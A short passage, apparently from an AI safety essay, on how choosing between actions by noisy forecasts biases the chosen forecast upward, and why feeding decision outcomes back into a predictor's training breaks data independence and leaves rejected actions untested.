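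The safety proof also offers little protection against a poor choice between A and B. Underestimating one row of the table is enough to divert her, without any coordination between errors. Consequence-invariance means that training doesn't push the errors in a harmful direction, but the way she uses the forecasts can still make them harmful. Suppose two actions each have a 50 percent chance of success, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. She takes the action that looks better, so the forecast she relies on is too high three times in four, and averages 5 points above the true chance.

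If she adds the results of her decisions to the dataset to correct such errors, the data will no longer be independent of the predictor's answers, because her earlier forecasts helped determine which results exist. Even if the developers accept this and treat the results purely as evidence, the results won't cover actions she always rejects. She or someone else would have to try those actions to find out whether she was wrong to reject them.
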